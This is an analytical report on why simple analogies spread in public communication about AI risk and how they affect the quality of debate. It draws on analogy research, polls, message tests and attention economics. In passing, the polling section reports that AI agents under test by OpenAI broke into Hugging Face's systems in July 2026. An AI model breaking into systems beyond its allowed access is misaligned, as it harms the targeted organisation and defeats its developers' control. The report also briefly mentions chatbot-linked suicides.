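# Simple analogies in public communication about AI risk: why they spread and what they do to debate

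## What does an analogy do, and what makes a public debate good?

Public discussion of the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) relies heavily on short comparisons with familiar things. One of the best known is with the Terminator, the humanlike killing machine from the 1984 film. LawAI's literature review *AI is Like…* collects 55 analogies for AI from the debates of experts, policymakers and the public. Some, such as AI as a product or a field of science, are so mild that few people would notice the comparison. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gathered over 12,000 responses in 12 months to learn which metaphors members of the public use for AI.

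Suppose a politician dismisses a question about AI safety by saying "that's just the Terminator". A listener may conclude that the danger is a walking robot, that the robot would have to hate people, and that all of this is far in the future, even though the politician has said nothing about what AI systems can do. Since the film is fiction, the listener may also conclude that anyone who worries about AI is treating fiction as a prediction. STOA (2021), the European Parliament's panel on science and technology, says speakers frequently bring up the Terminator to present concern about AI as an unjustified fear of fictional technology. In reply, STOA cites studies of Europeans' attitudes, which show that people overwhelmingly associate robots with production-line machines. Respondents broadly supported AI, and their worries were concrete, notably about employment. Although the politician made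 no claim about what other citizens fear, a listener who accepts her remark therefore ends up with a wrong idea of it.

### Terms

A comparison here means any analogy or metaphor that likens AI to something familiar. An analogy applies relations from a known thing to a less known one so that people can draw conclusions from them. A metaphor describes one thing as another without spelling out the likeness, as the politician's remark does. The familiar thing is the source (psychologists often say "base"), and the thing it is meant to explain is the target. The mapping is the list of which features of the source match which features of the target.

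Metaphor and analogy overlap. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, argues that many metaphors, perhaps most, are essentially analogies. When Romeo calls Juliet the sun, for example, he does not mean that she is yellow, hot or gaseous. Other metaphors transfer only one striking feature, as when someone calls a tall woman a giraffe.

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some aspects prominent and leaves others out. A comparison can frame an issue, but so can a statistic or the choice of whom to interview.

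### How an analogy produces conclusions

Gentner's paper set out a theory of how people get from "A is like B" to beliefs about A. She begins by observing that counting the features A and B share does not explain this. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else. Both also tend to be cylindrical, but that does not strengthen the analogy.

Gentner's theory, structure-mapping, divides what a person knows about a thing into objects, attributes and relations. An attribute describes one object, as in "the sun is yellow", while a relation links two or more, as in "the planet revolves around the sun". A relation can also link other relations, as in "the sun attracts the planet, and this causes the planet to revolve around it". Gentner calls this a higher-order relation.

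A listener who hears the hydrogen atom compared with the solar system first matches the sun to the nucleus and a planet to the electron because they play the same roles. In Gentner's account, the listener then carries over the relations between the source objects as conjectures about the target, but not the objects' own attributes. So the listener expects the electron to revolve around the nucleus but doesn't expect the nucleus to be yellow.

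People also leave out some relations. The sun is both more massive and hotter than the planet, but people carry over only the difference in mass. Gentner argues that this is because mass belongs to a connected system. If the planet outweighed the sun, the sun would revolve around the planet, whereas temperature doesn't affect which body orbits the other. She calls this preference for connected relations systematicity. It also explains why someone who hears heat compared to water, as an account of a warm house in winter, thinks of water leaking from a punctured vessel rather than sitting in a lidded one, since the leak involves a cause and an effect.

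Once listeners have aligned the two sides, they fill gaps in the target by copying over whatever belongs to the shared system in the source but is missing from the target. Each addition is a candidate inference, and these inferences supply the analogy's unspoken conclusions. The copying doesn't depend on whether the conclusions are true, so listeners can draw false ones as easily as true ones. Gentner insists on this point because an analogy that delivered only what the listener already found plausible could never teach anything new.

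Checking an analogy's inferences should stop the unsound ones. Gentner's encyclopedia article *Analogy* (2025) gives three criteria: the inferences must be structurally consistent, they must not contradict what the person already knows about the target, and, if the person has a goal, they should be relevant to it. Applying the second criterion takes knowledge of AI, and people who need the analogy because AI is unfamiliar to them have little.

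The Terminator remark works this way. The politician maps a filmgoer frightened by a screen robot onto a citizen worried about AI. The filmgoer's fear is mistaken because the robot does not exist, and the listener copies that causal link to the citizen's fear. A campaigner can use the same word but map the film's machines onto future AI systems and their makers onto AI companies. The listener then copies a different relation, that the machines turn on the people who built them. The two mappings lead to opposite conclusions, and a speaker who says only "Terminator" leaves the audience to choose between them.

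People may do this without noticing. Day and Gentner (2007) gave participants one example and later another with a similar structure. Participants used information from the first to understand the second, but reported no awareness of doing so. The effect depended on how the parts of the two examples corresponded, so it cannot be explained only by ideas that the first example had left in mind.

People also don't necessarily think of the source that would serve them best. Gentner's 2025 article describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino, who asked participants to construct a persuasive analogy for a new situation that paralleled a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Of the participants, 70% used the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when only the underlying relations matched. Experts show a smaller gap, but most people in the audience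 for a message about AI are not experts.

### Water, crowds and electric current

An analogy might still change only the words people use. A person may speak of current "flowing" without reasoning about water at all. Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, tested whether the source of an analogy also shapes people's conclusions. They chose simple electric circuits because the questions have right answers and because people picture current in two common ways. Some imagine water in pipes, and others imagine a crowd pushing through corridors, with each resistor (a component that hinders the current) as a narrow gate.

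The problems were about what happens to the current when a circuit with one battery and one resistor gets a second battery or resistor, either in series (one after the other) or in parallel (side by side).

| Added part | Current compared with the simple circuit | Picture that should help |
|---|---|---|
| Second battery in series | More | Either |
| Second battery in parallel | The same | Water: two reservoirs side by side stand no higher than one, so the pressure does not rise |
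| Second resistor in series | Less | Either |
| Second resistor in parallel | More | Crowd: two gates side by side let through twice as many people |

A beginner who assumes that more batteries mean more current and more resistors mean less will be right about series circuits but wrong about parallel ones. Gentner and Gentner predicted that people who pictured electricity as flowing water would do better on problems about batteries, and that people who pictured it as a moving crowd would do better on problems about resistors.

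In the first experiment, 36 high school and college students with little knowledge of physical science worked through the four problems and then reported how they had thought about electricity. The analysis covered only the 15 who had pictured it the same way throughout. Seven had pictured water and eight had pictured moving objects. Those in the water group also had to show that they understood how reservoirs behave. The predicted pattern appeared and was statistically significant (F(1,13) = 4.53, p < .05). But these students had come with their own ways of picturing electricity and reported them only after answering, so some other difference between the groups could explain the result.

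The second experiment addressed that by teaching each of eighteen students one of three analogies: water driven by a reservoir, water driven by a pump, or a crowd of mice urged on by a loudspeaker. The mouse group did better on parallel resistors, as predicted. Its members said the current would be at least as great as with one resistor 93% of the time, compared with 63% for the two water groups combined. That scoring is lenient because it counts "equal" as correct when the right answer is "greater". On a stricter task, the mouse group scored 71%, the pump group 50% and the reservoir group 40%, but the differences were not statistically significant.

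The prediction about batteries failed. The reservoir group had no advantage on parallel batteries, and on one of the two tasks the mouse group beat both water groups. Gentner and Gentner went back to the students' answers about the sources themselves and found that the reservoir group got only 35% of the questions about water flow right. The likely reason for the failure is that the students could not apply a distinction they had never grasped. A one-page lesson may also have been too little to make everyone adopt the new picture.

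Gentner and Gentner call the two experiments "clear evidence" that analogies generate inferences. That seems a little strong, given that the analysis included 33 people and one of the two main predictions for the taught pictures failed, though later work on unnoticed inference supports the same conclusion. The failed prediction may be the more useful result for public debate. A listener who misunderstands how governments keep nuclear weapons in check will apply that mistake to AI when told that AI is like nuclear weapons. Neither picture of electricity is simply wrong, since each makes some questions easy and leaves people stuck on others. Whether a comparison is good therefore depends on what the listener has to work out with it.

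### The risks a message may be about

A public debate about AI has to consider several different risks. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, such as committing fraud or breaking into computers. In an accident, a system causes harm that nobody intended, as when a medical tool misreads a scan. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Harm to jobs and relationships is more gradual, as people lose work or pay, or come to rely on a chatbot for the company they once had from other people. Existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, describes how bad an outcome would be, not how it comes about. People mostly raise it in connection with loss of control, though misuse could in principle lead to such an outcome too. These risks need different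 remedies. Restricting access to a powerful system may hinder a criminal, for example, but it doesn't help a translator who has lost her clients.

### Four tests of a public debate

Judging whether a comparison helps or harms requires some idea of what a good debate looks like. Four tests will do for the purpose:

1. People's beliefs are accurate. Where experts themselves disagree, as they do about the size of the risk from AI, an accurate belief includes knowing that they disagree.
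2. People can tell different risks and remedies apart.
3. Claims come with reasons.
4. Errors get corrected, so that a claim loses ground once someone has shown it to be false.

We devised this standard for this report. It suits the question of how analogies affect an audience, but someone who cared most about civility, or about who gets to speak, would choose a different one.

The most similar established measure is the Discourse Quality Index. Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Political Deliberation*, based it on the work of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could accept its consequences, and that people should establish this by argument. Coders pick out the parts of a speech that contain a demand and score them in seven categories: whether the speaker could take part freely, how fully she justified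 the demand, whose interests she appealed to, how much respect she showed for groups, for other people's demands and for counterarguments, and whether she offered a compromise.

The scale for how fully a speaker justifies a demand runs from 0, for no reason, to 3, for at least two complete justifications. A speaker who gives a reason without linking it to the demand, or who supports a conclusion only with illustrations, scores 1, "inferior justification". Steenbergen and colleagues tried the index on a February 1998 House of Commons debate about policy for women. One member suggested that parents who needed no receipts could spend their childcare allowance on washing machines. She scored 1 because she offered no argument or evidence that they would. Another argued for taxing men and women separately, saying it helps abused women find the courage to leave, and scored 2. By the same rule, "AI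 is like the Terminator, so ban it" would presumably score 1. It could score 2 if the speaker said which feature AI shares with the Terminator and why a ban would deal with it.

Two of the index's designers scored the 56 speeches that contained demands and agreed on 461 of 504 judgments (91%). They agreed on only 73% of judgments about how fully speakers had justified their demands, so even trained readers with written rules disagree fairly often about what counts as a complete reason.

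The index matches the third test closely and the fourth in part, since it records whether a speaker ignores, disparages, acknowledges or values a counterargument. It has no category for whether anyone later drops a refuted claim. It also doesn't measure accuracy or whether people tell different risks apart. Steenbergen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not code the substance of arguments, so a speaker can reach the top score for justification with two complete inferences from false premises. This is a serious gap when assessing comparisons, because a false analogy can be coherent.

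Another difficulty is that research on deliberation has never set thresholds for high and low quality, as Bächtiger and Lindell point out. The four tests have no thresholds either, but they can show that one way of talking about AI leaves an audience better informed than another, or better able to tell misuse from loss of control.

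## How much attention does AI risk get, and which messages win it?

A comparison can inform or mislead people only if they take it in, and most people have other things on their minds. Polls about AI measure either concern, which is how worried people say they are when asked about it, or salience, which is how important they rate it compared with other issues. A voter can be sincerely frightened of AI and still choose a candidate based on petrol prices.

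### Concern when pollsters ask about AI

Many Americans say they are concerned about AI, but more of them see it as a serious risk to society than to themselves. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 US adults from October 2025. On a five-point scale, 48.6% chose one of the two highest answers for risk to society, 34.7% for risk to the average American and 24.1% for risk to themselves. The summary labels those two answers "very" and "extremely" risky, but the tables label them "mostly" and "very", so people may have been less alarmed than the summary suggests. The survey did not include a question ranking AI against other issues, but people who expect AI to hurt mainly others have less reason to put it ahead of their own bills.

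In polls from the autumn of 2026, Americans worried about several kinds of AI risk. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,051 adults in which most worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people will use the models to harm others. Respondents wanted development to slow down, but very few wanted it to stop.

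Americans worry about some of these risks more than others. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% called the hacking of secure computer systems a "high risk" of AI's growth. 65% said the same of the loss of many jobs, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% of rising inequality. Human extinction came last of these, though a third (33%) still called it a high risk.

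Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who responded to the AP-NORC poll, told a reporter that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He could picture that happening on Interstate 35. For anything worse, he turned to *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said people relate to it.

### Salience against other issues

People rank AI well below several other problems. The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for responsible AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025 for *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet 57% of them were concerned about AI's effect on jobs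 and 60% about its effect on relationships. Various polls also found that around 60% of people were concerned about loss of control.

Newer evidence comes from three polls about the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) gives the share of registered voters who called each of 16 issues very important to their vote. An AP-NORC poll, summarised in National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*, asked what the next Congress should put first. The AP Voter Poll asked roughly 100,000 voters which issues were "crucial" to their choice. Boston 25 News reports that poll's figure for AI in *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026) and its figure for corruption in *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026).

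| What voters said | AI | An issue near the top | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very important to my vote | 44% | The economy: 84% | Pew Research Center |
| A high priority for Congress | About 40% (new laws on AI) | Lower living costs: about 80% | National Herald |
| Crucial to my vote | About 25% | Government corruption: more than 50% | Boston 25 News, Boston 25 News |

At 44% in Pew's poll, AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues, just behind abortion and gun policy and just ahead of climate policy. That is low for something most people say is moving too fast, but AI is hardly obscure. Its rank can also depend on which issues are listed. In a September poll by Emerson, AI regulation came directly after immigration and petrol prices, according to UA.News' *Emerson ranked war with Iran first among voting factors*. That account is second-hand and does not give the full list of issues, so it is weak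 evidence against Pew's result.

Low salience for "AI" as an issue may also understate how often people have AI in mind, because they can count it as part of another issue. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) found that half of US adults were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy. That is about the same as the 48% who were very concerned about people being unable to find work, but well below the 74% for petrol and energy prices. In Sweden, respondents to a similar Seismic survey, published by the think tank Futurion (2026), named war, terrorism, crime and violence as the biggest problems in society and expected AI to make all of them worse.

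### Did the events of summer 2026 raise salience?

The autumn polls followed alarming news. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By late September, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models. The polls don't show whether AI then rose on the public's list of problems, because none of these pollsters reports asking the same ranking question before and after the events. Pew compares several issues with 2022 but has no earlier figure for AI. Seismic asked in its 2025 survey about problems in society rather than reasons for voting, and the survey's Swedish results came out in June 2026, before the break-in.

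*More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which 27% of US workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. The poll measures concern rather than salience, and a yearly comparison cannot show whether the summer's news caused the increase. Any rise in salience had still left AI well below the top issues in the autumn polls, where only about a quarter of midterm voters called it crucial, even after the break-in and the pause.

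Views of AI may divide more by party than they did in 2025. In that year's Wisconsin survey, 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans chose one of the two highest answers for AI's risk to society. A year later, 54% of voters backing Democrats told Pew that AI was very important to their vote, against 34% of those backing Republicans. In the ABC poll that year, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans called extinction a high risk. These questions differ too much to prove that a gap has opened. If one has, Republicans may resist an analogy simply because a Democratic politician made it popular.

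### What people know, and what a political speech changes

People who give AI little attention have few facts with which to check a comparison. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. It asked them whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work by prediction techniques (the right answer), a predefined set of rules, or a form of intelligence that replicates the human brain. In the control group, 24% chose correctly, even though they stood to earn half a dollar or half a euro for it. Random guessing would give 33%, so unless many people skipped the question, a good number had a wrong idea of how AI works rather than no idea. One of the wrong answers is itself a comparison, with the brain.

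People had opinions despite their lack of knowledge. In the same group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and 45% said they would sign a petition about automation and AI.

In an experiment within the survey, Battiston and colleagues randomly assigned people to read one of three statements by an invented politician, or no statement (the control group). The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised to do both. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements. The table shows the difference from the control group in percentage points.

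| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The paper's subtitle, "politicizing AI reduces mobilization potential", is true of the optimistic and balanced statements but not of the pessimistic one, which left willingness to sign about where it was. The drop came from people who had no clear view beforehand of how AI would affect work, the group one would expect to be least attentive. Perhaps hearing a politician say that nobody knows what will happen, or that all will be well, gives such people a reason not to get involved, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

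At the end of the survey, respondents could follow a link to sign. Almost 43% of the whole sample had said they would, and about 3% did. Battiston and colleagues could not match signatures to the statements, so the table shows only effects on what people said they would do. When 2,991 of the respondents answered a follow-up about two months later, the groups no longer differed in their policy preferences.

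The statements were about jobs, wages and productivity, not extinction. They were also three paragraphs long, and respondents had to answer questions about them correctly before going on, so they were read with a care that most messages about AI are not.

### A contest between 18 messages

Campaigners want to know which subject is most likely to move an audience that pays little attention. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, tested this on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

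The test used maximum difference scaling. Each screen showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Each respondent saw 15 screens, so each message came up about three times. A message scores high if people often pick it as best and seldom as worst, and around zero if they pick it equally often as best and worst. Because respondents had to choose between messages, the test is a better model of scarce attention than a question about concern on an ordinary rating scale, where people can call everything very important, as many do in polls.

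Messages about jobs came first and those about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Existential risk did badly in so many groups that chance is an unlikely explanation, but the result doesn't fully support the paper's conclusions. The scores only compare the 18 messages with each other, so they don't show whether any of them persuaded people. Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one line, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", and without it the theme's average was zero. A better or worse sentence about extinction could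 have changed that theme's score too. The campaigners who wrote the messages argue for talking about everyday harms, and they may have been better at writing about those.

The test varied the theme and the rhetorical approach, such as stressing a risk or telling a story, but it did not compare a message containing an analogy, such as "AI is like nuclear weapons", with the same claim without one. Its results therefore indicate which subjects Americans found compelling in late 2025, but not whether an analogy makes a message more compelling.

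The biggest gap is between picking a message and acting on it. The test did not measure behaviour, and the petitions on Change.org show how few people do what they say they will. Messages about jobs may be especially unlikely to lead to action. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people care deeply about their jobs but rarely connect the danger to politics, because they think it is up to them to retrain. The pessimistic statement in Battiston and colleagues' experiment, which was in effect a long message about jobs, made people more likely to want intervention but no more likely to say they would sign a petition.

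### Do people turn away from extinction because it makes them think of death?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with things they cannot relate to their own lives. The first reason draws on terror management theory, which holds that people reminded that they will die defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world, and may push the reminder away. On this basis, Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the message "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches people's attention because it is bold, but that most of them then dismiss it. The message is the title of a 2025 book about superhuman AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

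People may tune out warnings of extinction because they avoid thinking about death, but the evidence for this is thin. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experiment testing it for AI, and their own results fit it badly. The theme of weapons of mass destruction, which also involves mass death, beat existential risk. The children's theme drew much of its force from cases of young people who killed themselves after talking to chatbots, which focus group participants raised repeatedly. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed low even after the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023, whereas searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 with the news of a 16-year-old's death, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. Trippenbach and colleagues note that search data are volatile, but these searches also suggest that people were not avoiding the subject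 of death.

Familiarity explains both results better than the theory does. If the theory covers only fear of one's own death, and not the death of a stranger's child, it can account for the suicides but not for the weapons. Parents can imagine losing a child to a chatbot, and most people have seen pictures of a destroyed city. Trippenbach and colleagues also appeal to familiarity when they discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that moved the public. They argue that its audience had learned about Hiroshima at school, and that many had lived through the bombing of the Second World War. If extinction messages lack familiarity, a comparison with nuclear weapons might supply some of it, though nobody has tested that with this method.

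Another, simpler explanation is that many people find extinction unlikely. In the ABC poll, twice as many Americans saw a high risk of job losses as saw a high risk of extinction. People who doubt that extinction will happen don't need to defend themselves against the thought of it, and they ignore the message as they ignore other claims they don't believe. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" may work as the title of a book that supplies the reasons, but on its own it states a conclusion without a reason and would score 0 for justification on the Discourse Quality Index.

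### Everyday harms as a way in

Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to start with jobs and children, then press for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and liability for developers. They cite the precedent of environmental policy, where separate worries about clean air, wildlife and energy grew into a single agenda. They treat this precedent as a guide rather than a prediction, and they concede that a campaign about children and chatbots could win only parental controls.

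Campaigning on an easier subject, such as job loss, might draw more attention to AI, but it does little to help people tell different risks and remedies apart. Someone who joins a campaign to save her job probably wants retraining or a tax on automation, and has learned nothing about loss of control. Campaigners who want her to support audits would still have to do the slow work of explaining the connection, which they chose the easier subject to avoid.

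Some critics of extinction stories have nearly the opposite worry, that the stories attract too much attention and distract people from present harms, such as biased decisions by AI systems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, published in PNAS. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophic risks and did not reduce concern about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms to begin with, which is consistent with the ABC poll and the order of themes in the message test.

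A few headlines were enough to make participants in the experiments more concerned. This is also evidence against Trippenbach and colleagues' suggestion that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with extinction. A slogan that tells readers they will die is harsher than a headline, so it could still backfire.

The result is reassuring about whether extinction warnings distract individuals from other AI risks. A person can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about bias, and a survey lets them report both. But front pages and parliamentary timetables have less space for competing concerns, so extinction stories could push other stories out of the news even if they never change how much any reader cares about bias. An experiment that gives participants the headlines to read cannot detect that effect.

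## Why does scarce attention favour a simple comparison?

A person can worry about AI and still have good reasons not to read about it. The economist Anthony Downs made the general argument for politics in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957). He treats learning as one more use of scarce time, worth doing only while its benefits outweigh what people give up for it. Even free information takes time to absorb.

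### Rational ignorance

A voter who studies the parties gains by supporting the right one instead of the wrong one, but only if her own vote decides the election. Learning therefore pays only if

*p* × *V* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that her vote is decisive, *V* is what the better result is worth to her, and *c* is the cost of learning.

Suppose the chance that her vote decides the election is one in ten million, and the better result is worth $100,000 to her. Her expected gain from voting for the better party is then one cent. If she values her time at $10 an hour, an hour of reading takes time worth a thousand times that gain. One cent is also an overestimate of what the reading is worth, since it assumes that she would have voted for the wrong party without it. Downs concludes that most citizens do best to stay uninformed, and he calls this rational ignorance.

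The odds in this example are realistic. *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* puts the chance that one vote decides a close US presidential election, such as 1992's, at about one in ten million. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, found the same odds in 2008 for voters in the four states where a vote was most likely to matter. The national average was one in 60 million, which reduces the return on a $100,000 stake to a sixth of a cent.

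The calculation changes if the voter cares about other people. As Star Tribune's *Statistically speaking, does it make sense for you to vote?* points out, a decisive vote affects 300 million people. If the better president is worth $100 to each of them, the stake is $30 billion, and a one in ten million chance of deciding the result is worth $3,000. Suppose a few hours of reading make the voter one percentage point more likely to pick the better candidate. The reading is then worth $30, which might just cover her time. Someone who believes that AI could cause human extinction would put the stake far higher. So a small chance of deciding the result makes ignorance rational only if the voter also cares mainly about her own gain, doubts that reading would improve her choice, or sees little difference between the candidates on AI.

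Downs describes a stream of "free" information that reaches everyone, even people who never look anything up, through small talk with friends, a newspaper at the barber's or the car radio on the way to work. Messages about AI have to reach most people this way. A radio item has room for "AI is like nuclear weapons", but not for an account of how companies train and test their systems.

Downs also thought that ignorance creates a demand for shortcuts. Comparing every policy of every party would take too long, so voters compare ideologies and treat them as samples of the policies. Parties supply ideologies because voters want them. An analogy for AI meets a similar demand by giving people a view of the whole subject without the details.

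But Downs gives a reason to trust ideologies that doesn't apply to comparisons. A party that drops its ideology, or acts against it in office, looks unreliable and loses votes. Speakers face no similar penalty when a comparison fails. A politician who likens AI to nuclear weapons in one speech can liken it to electricity in the next, and few listeners will hold her to either. Downs also expected persuaders to give uncertain voters only the facts that favour their own side. Comparisons make this easy, because a speaker can liken AI to something whose best-known features suit her cause without saying anything false.

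### One familiar word for many relations

Even a willing listener can hold only a limited amount in mind while thinking. Psychologists call this capacity working memory and measure it in chunks. A chunk is anything the mind treats as a single unit, such as a familiar phone number. George Miller put the limit at about seven chunks in 1956, and Nelson Cowan at about four in 2001.

Suppose a speaker wants to say that AI could kill very many people, that rival states are racing to build it, that none of them wants to stop alone, and that inspectors could enforce an agreement between them. Someone new to the subject has to keep four separate claims in mind to see how they fit together. For anyone who knows about the Cold War, "nuclear weapons" is a single chunk that already connects the race, the danger and the treaties. In Gentner's account, people also prefer to carry over connected relations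 when they apply a familiar case to a new one. The listener can therefore take in the whole argument by remembering one familiar thing.

A comparison doesn't save a listener effort if she doesn't know its source well, which was probably the trouble with the reservoir analogy for electric current. When AI is compared to nuclear weapons, a listener who has never heard of arms inspections will picture an explosion rather than a treaty.

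### What survives a retelling

People who hear a message often pass it on, and they lose some of it each time. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) measured this loss in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, using 15 chains of up to ten people who talked about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent they knew almost nothing about. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles and then discussed triclosan with a second person for as long as they liked. The second person then talked to a third, and so on down the chain. The researchers recorded the conversations, identified 61 pieces of information in them, and tracked each piece along the chains.

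In the chain the paper presents as typical, the opening conversation contained 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the next conversation, and only three reached the end, each of them distorted. Participants added seven pieces, two of which lasted to the end. Across all the chains, losses were heaviest at the start, and after the first two positions each piece had about a 20% chance of disappearing at every step. The chains also came to focus on different topics, such as Greenpeace protests in one and breastfeeding in another.

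The tone of the message lasted better than its facts, and alarming statements lasted better than reassuring ones. Moussaïd and colleagues' fitted curves imply that 24% of the negative statements about triclosan remained at the tenth position in the chain, compared with 11% of the positive ones. Listeners' views of the danger moved towards the tone of what they heard (correlation 0.55). Speakers also adjusted the tone to suit their own views, though that link was weaker (0.25).

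The participants in this experiment were already fairly worried about chemicals in food and cosmetics, so the results don't show that retelling always makes people more afraid. In the accompanying computer simulations, a group gradually shifts a message towards what its members believed at the start. A group that thinks AI is harmless could make a frightening message less alarming in the same way.

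The table uses simple arithmetic to illustrate why complicated messages are less likely to survive retelling intact. It covers five retellings and assumes that each element of a message survives independently of the others. The 95% survival rate is invented, while 80% is roughly the rate in the triclosan chains after their first two positions.

| Chance that an element survives one retelling | One-element message intact | Ten-element message intact | Elements left out of ten, on average |
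|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 8% | 7.7 |
| 80% | 33% | About 1 in 70,000 | 3.3 |

The long message almost never arrives whole, but it still delivers more than the short one. At a survival rate of 95%, more than seven of its ten elements get through on average. Losing the others does little harm if the elements are separate facts, but one missing step can ruin an argument. Losing a qualification can also do harm. Dropping the second half of "AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons if companies build systems they can't control" changes the claim.

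A comparison may do better than the table suggests because its parts aren't independent. Someone who remembers only "nuclear weapons" can work out the arms race and the treaties from what she already knows, though her version may not match the speaker's. If she forgets an item in a list, she can't recover it from the others. The triclosan experiment didn't test this, since it didn't compare messages with and without an analogy. Losses from retelling matter most when people use their own words, because a video clip or a shared link copies the original exactly.

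### Competition between issues

Attention is scarce for institutions too. *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk, 1988) calls the places where societies discuss their problems "public arenas". These include newspapers, television, parliaments, courts and campaign groups. Each arena has a limited carrying capacity, such as the columns in a newspaper or the hours a committee has for hearings. Members of the public also have limited time, and limited compassion to spare for troubles beyond their own. The number of problems that become prominent therefore depends on the capacity of the arenas rather than the number of problems that exist.

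In this account, problems compete for space, and those that get it tend to be dramatic, new, and in line with the culture and with powerful interests. Attention in one arena also spreads to others, so a story that gets a lot of newspaper coverage may soon come up in a committee. AI has to compete with petrol prices and war, which voters rank well above it. A comparison can help because it is short and can carry over some of the drama of whatever AI is compared to. But editors who want something new have less use for a comparison they have already printed many times.

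Competition also determines when people pay attention. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), Downs described an issue-attention cycle with five stages. First, a problem exists but only specialists and campaigners care about it. Second, a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that society can solve the problem. Third, they learn how much a solution would cost. Fourth, interest falls as some lose heart and others get bored. Fifth, the issue leaves the centre of public view, though it usually still gets more attention than it did at the start, and any agencies or laws created in the meantime remain. Downs's example was the environment, which he expected to fade more slowly than most issues.

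If public interest in AI follows this pattern, most people will hear about it in short bursts after events such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Journalists then have a day or two to explain an unfamiliar subject, and a comparison their audience already knows saves them time. Campaigners who wait for such an event before thinking of an explanation will probably be too late. But the cycle describes how attention to some past problems rose and fell, and we can't tell from it whether attention to AI will do the same. Downs thought it applied to problems that most people don't suffer from directly, which may no longer be true of AI if many people lose their jobs to it.

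### "You Get About Five Words"

Many people who write about AI risk know a cruder version of these arguments. In *You Get About Five Words*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, Arnold (2019) argues that the more people a message has to coordinate, the shorter it must be. Two colleagues who talk for three hours every working day can exchange 4.3 million words in a year. Ten people might each read a few books, about 200,000 words. A hundred people might read several blog posts, and a thousand might read one. With several thousand people, "you have about five words".

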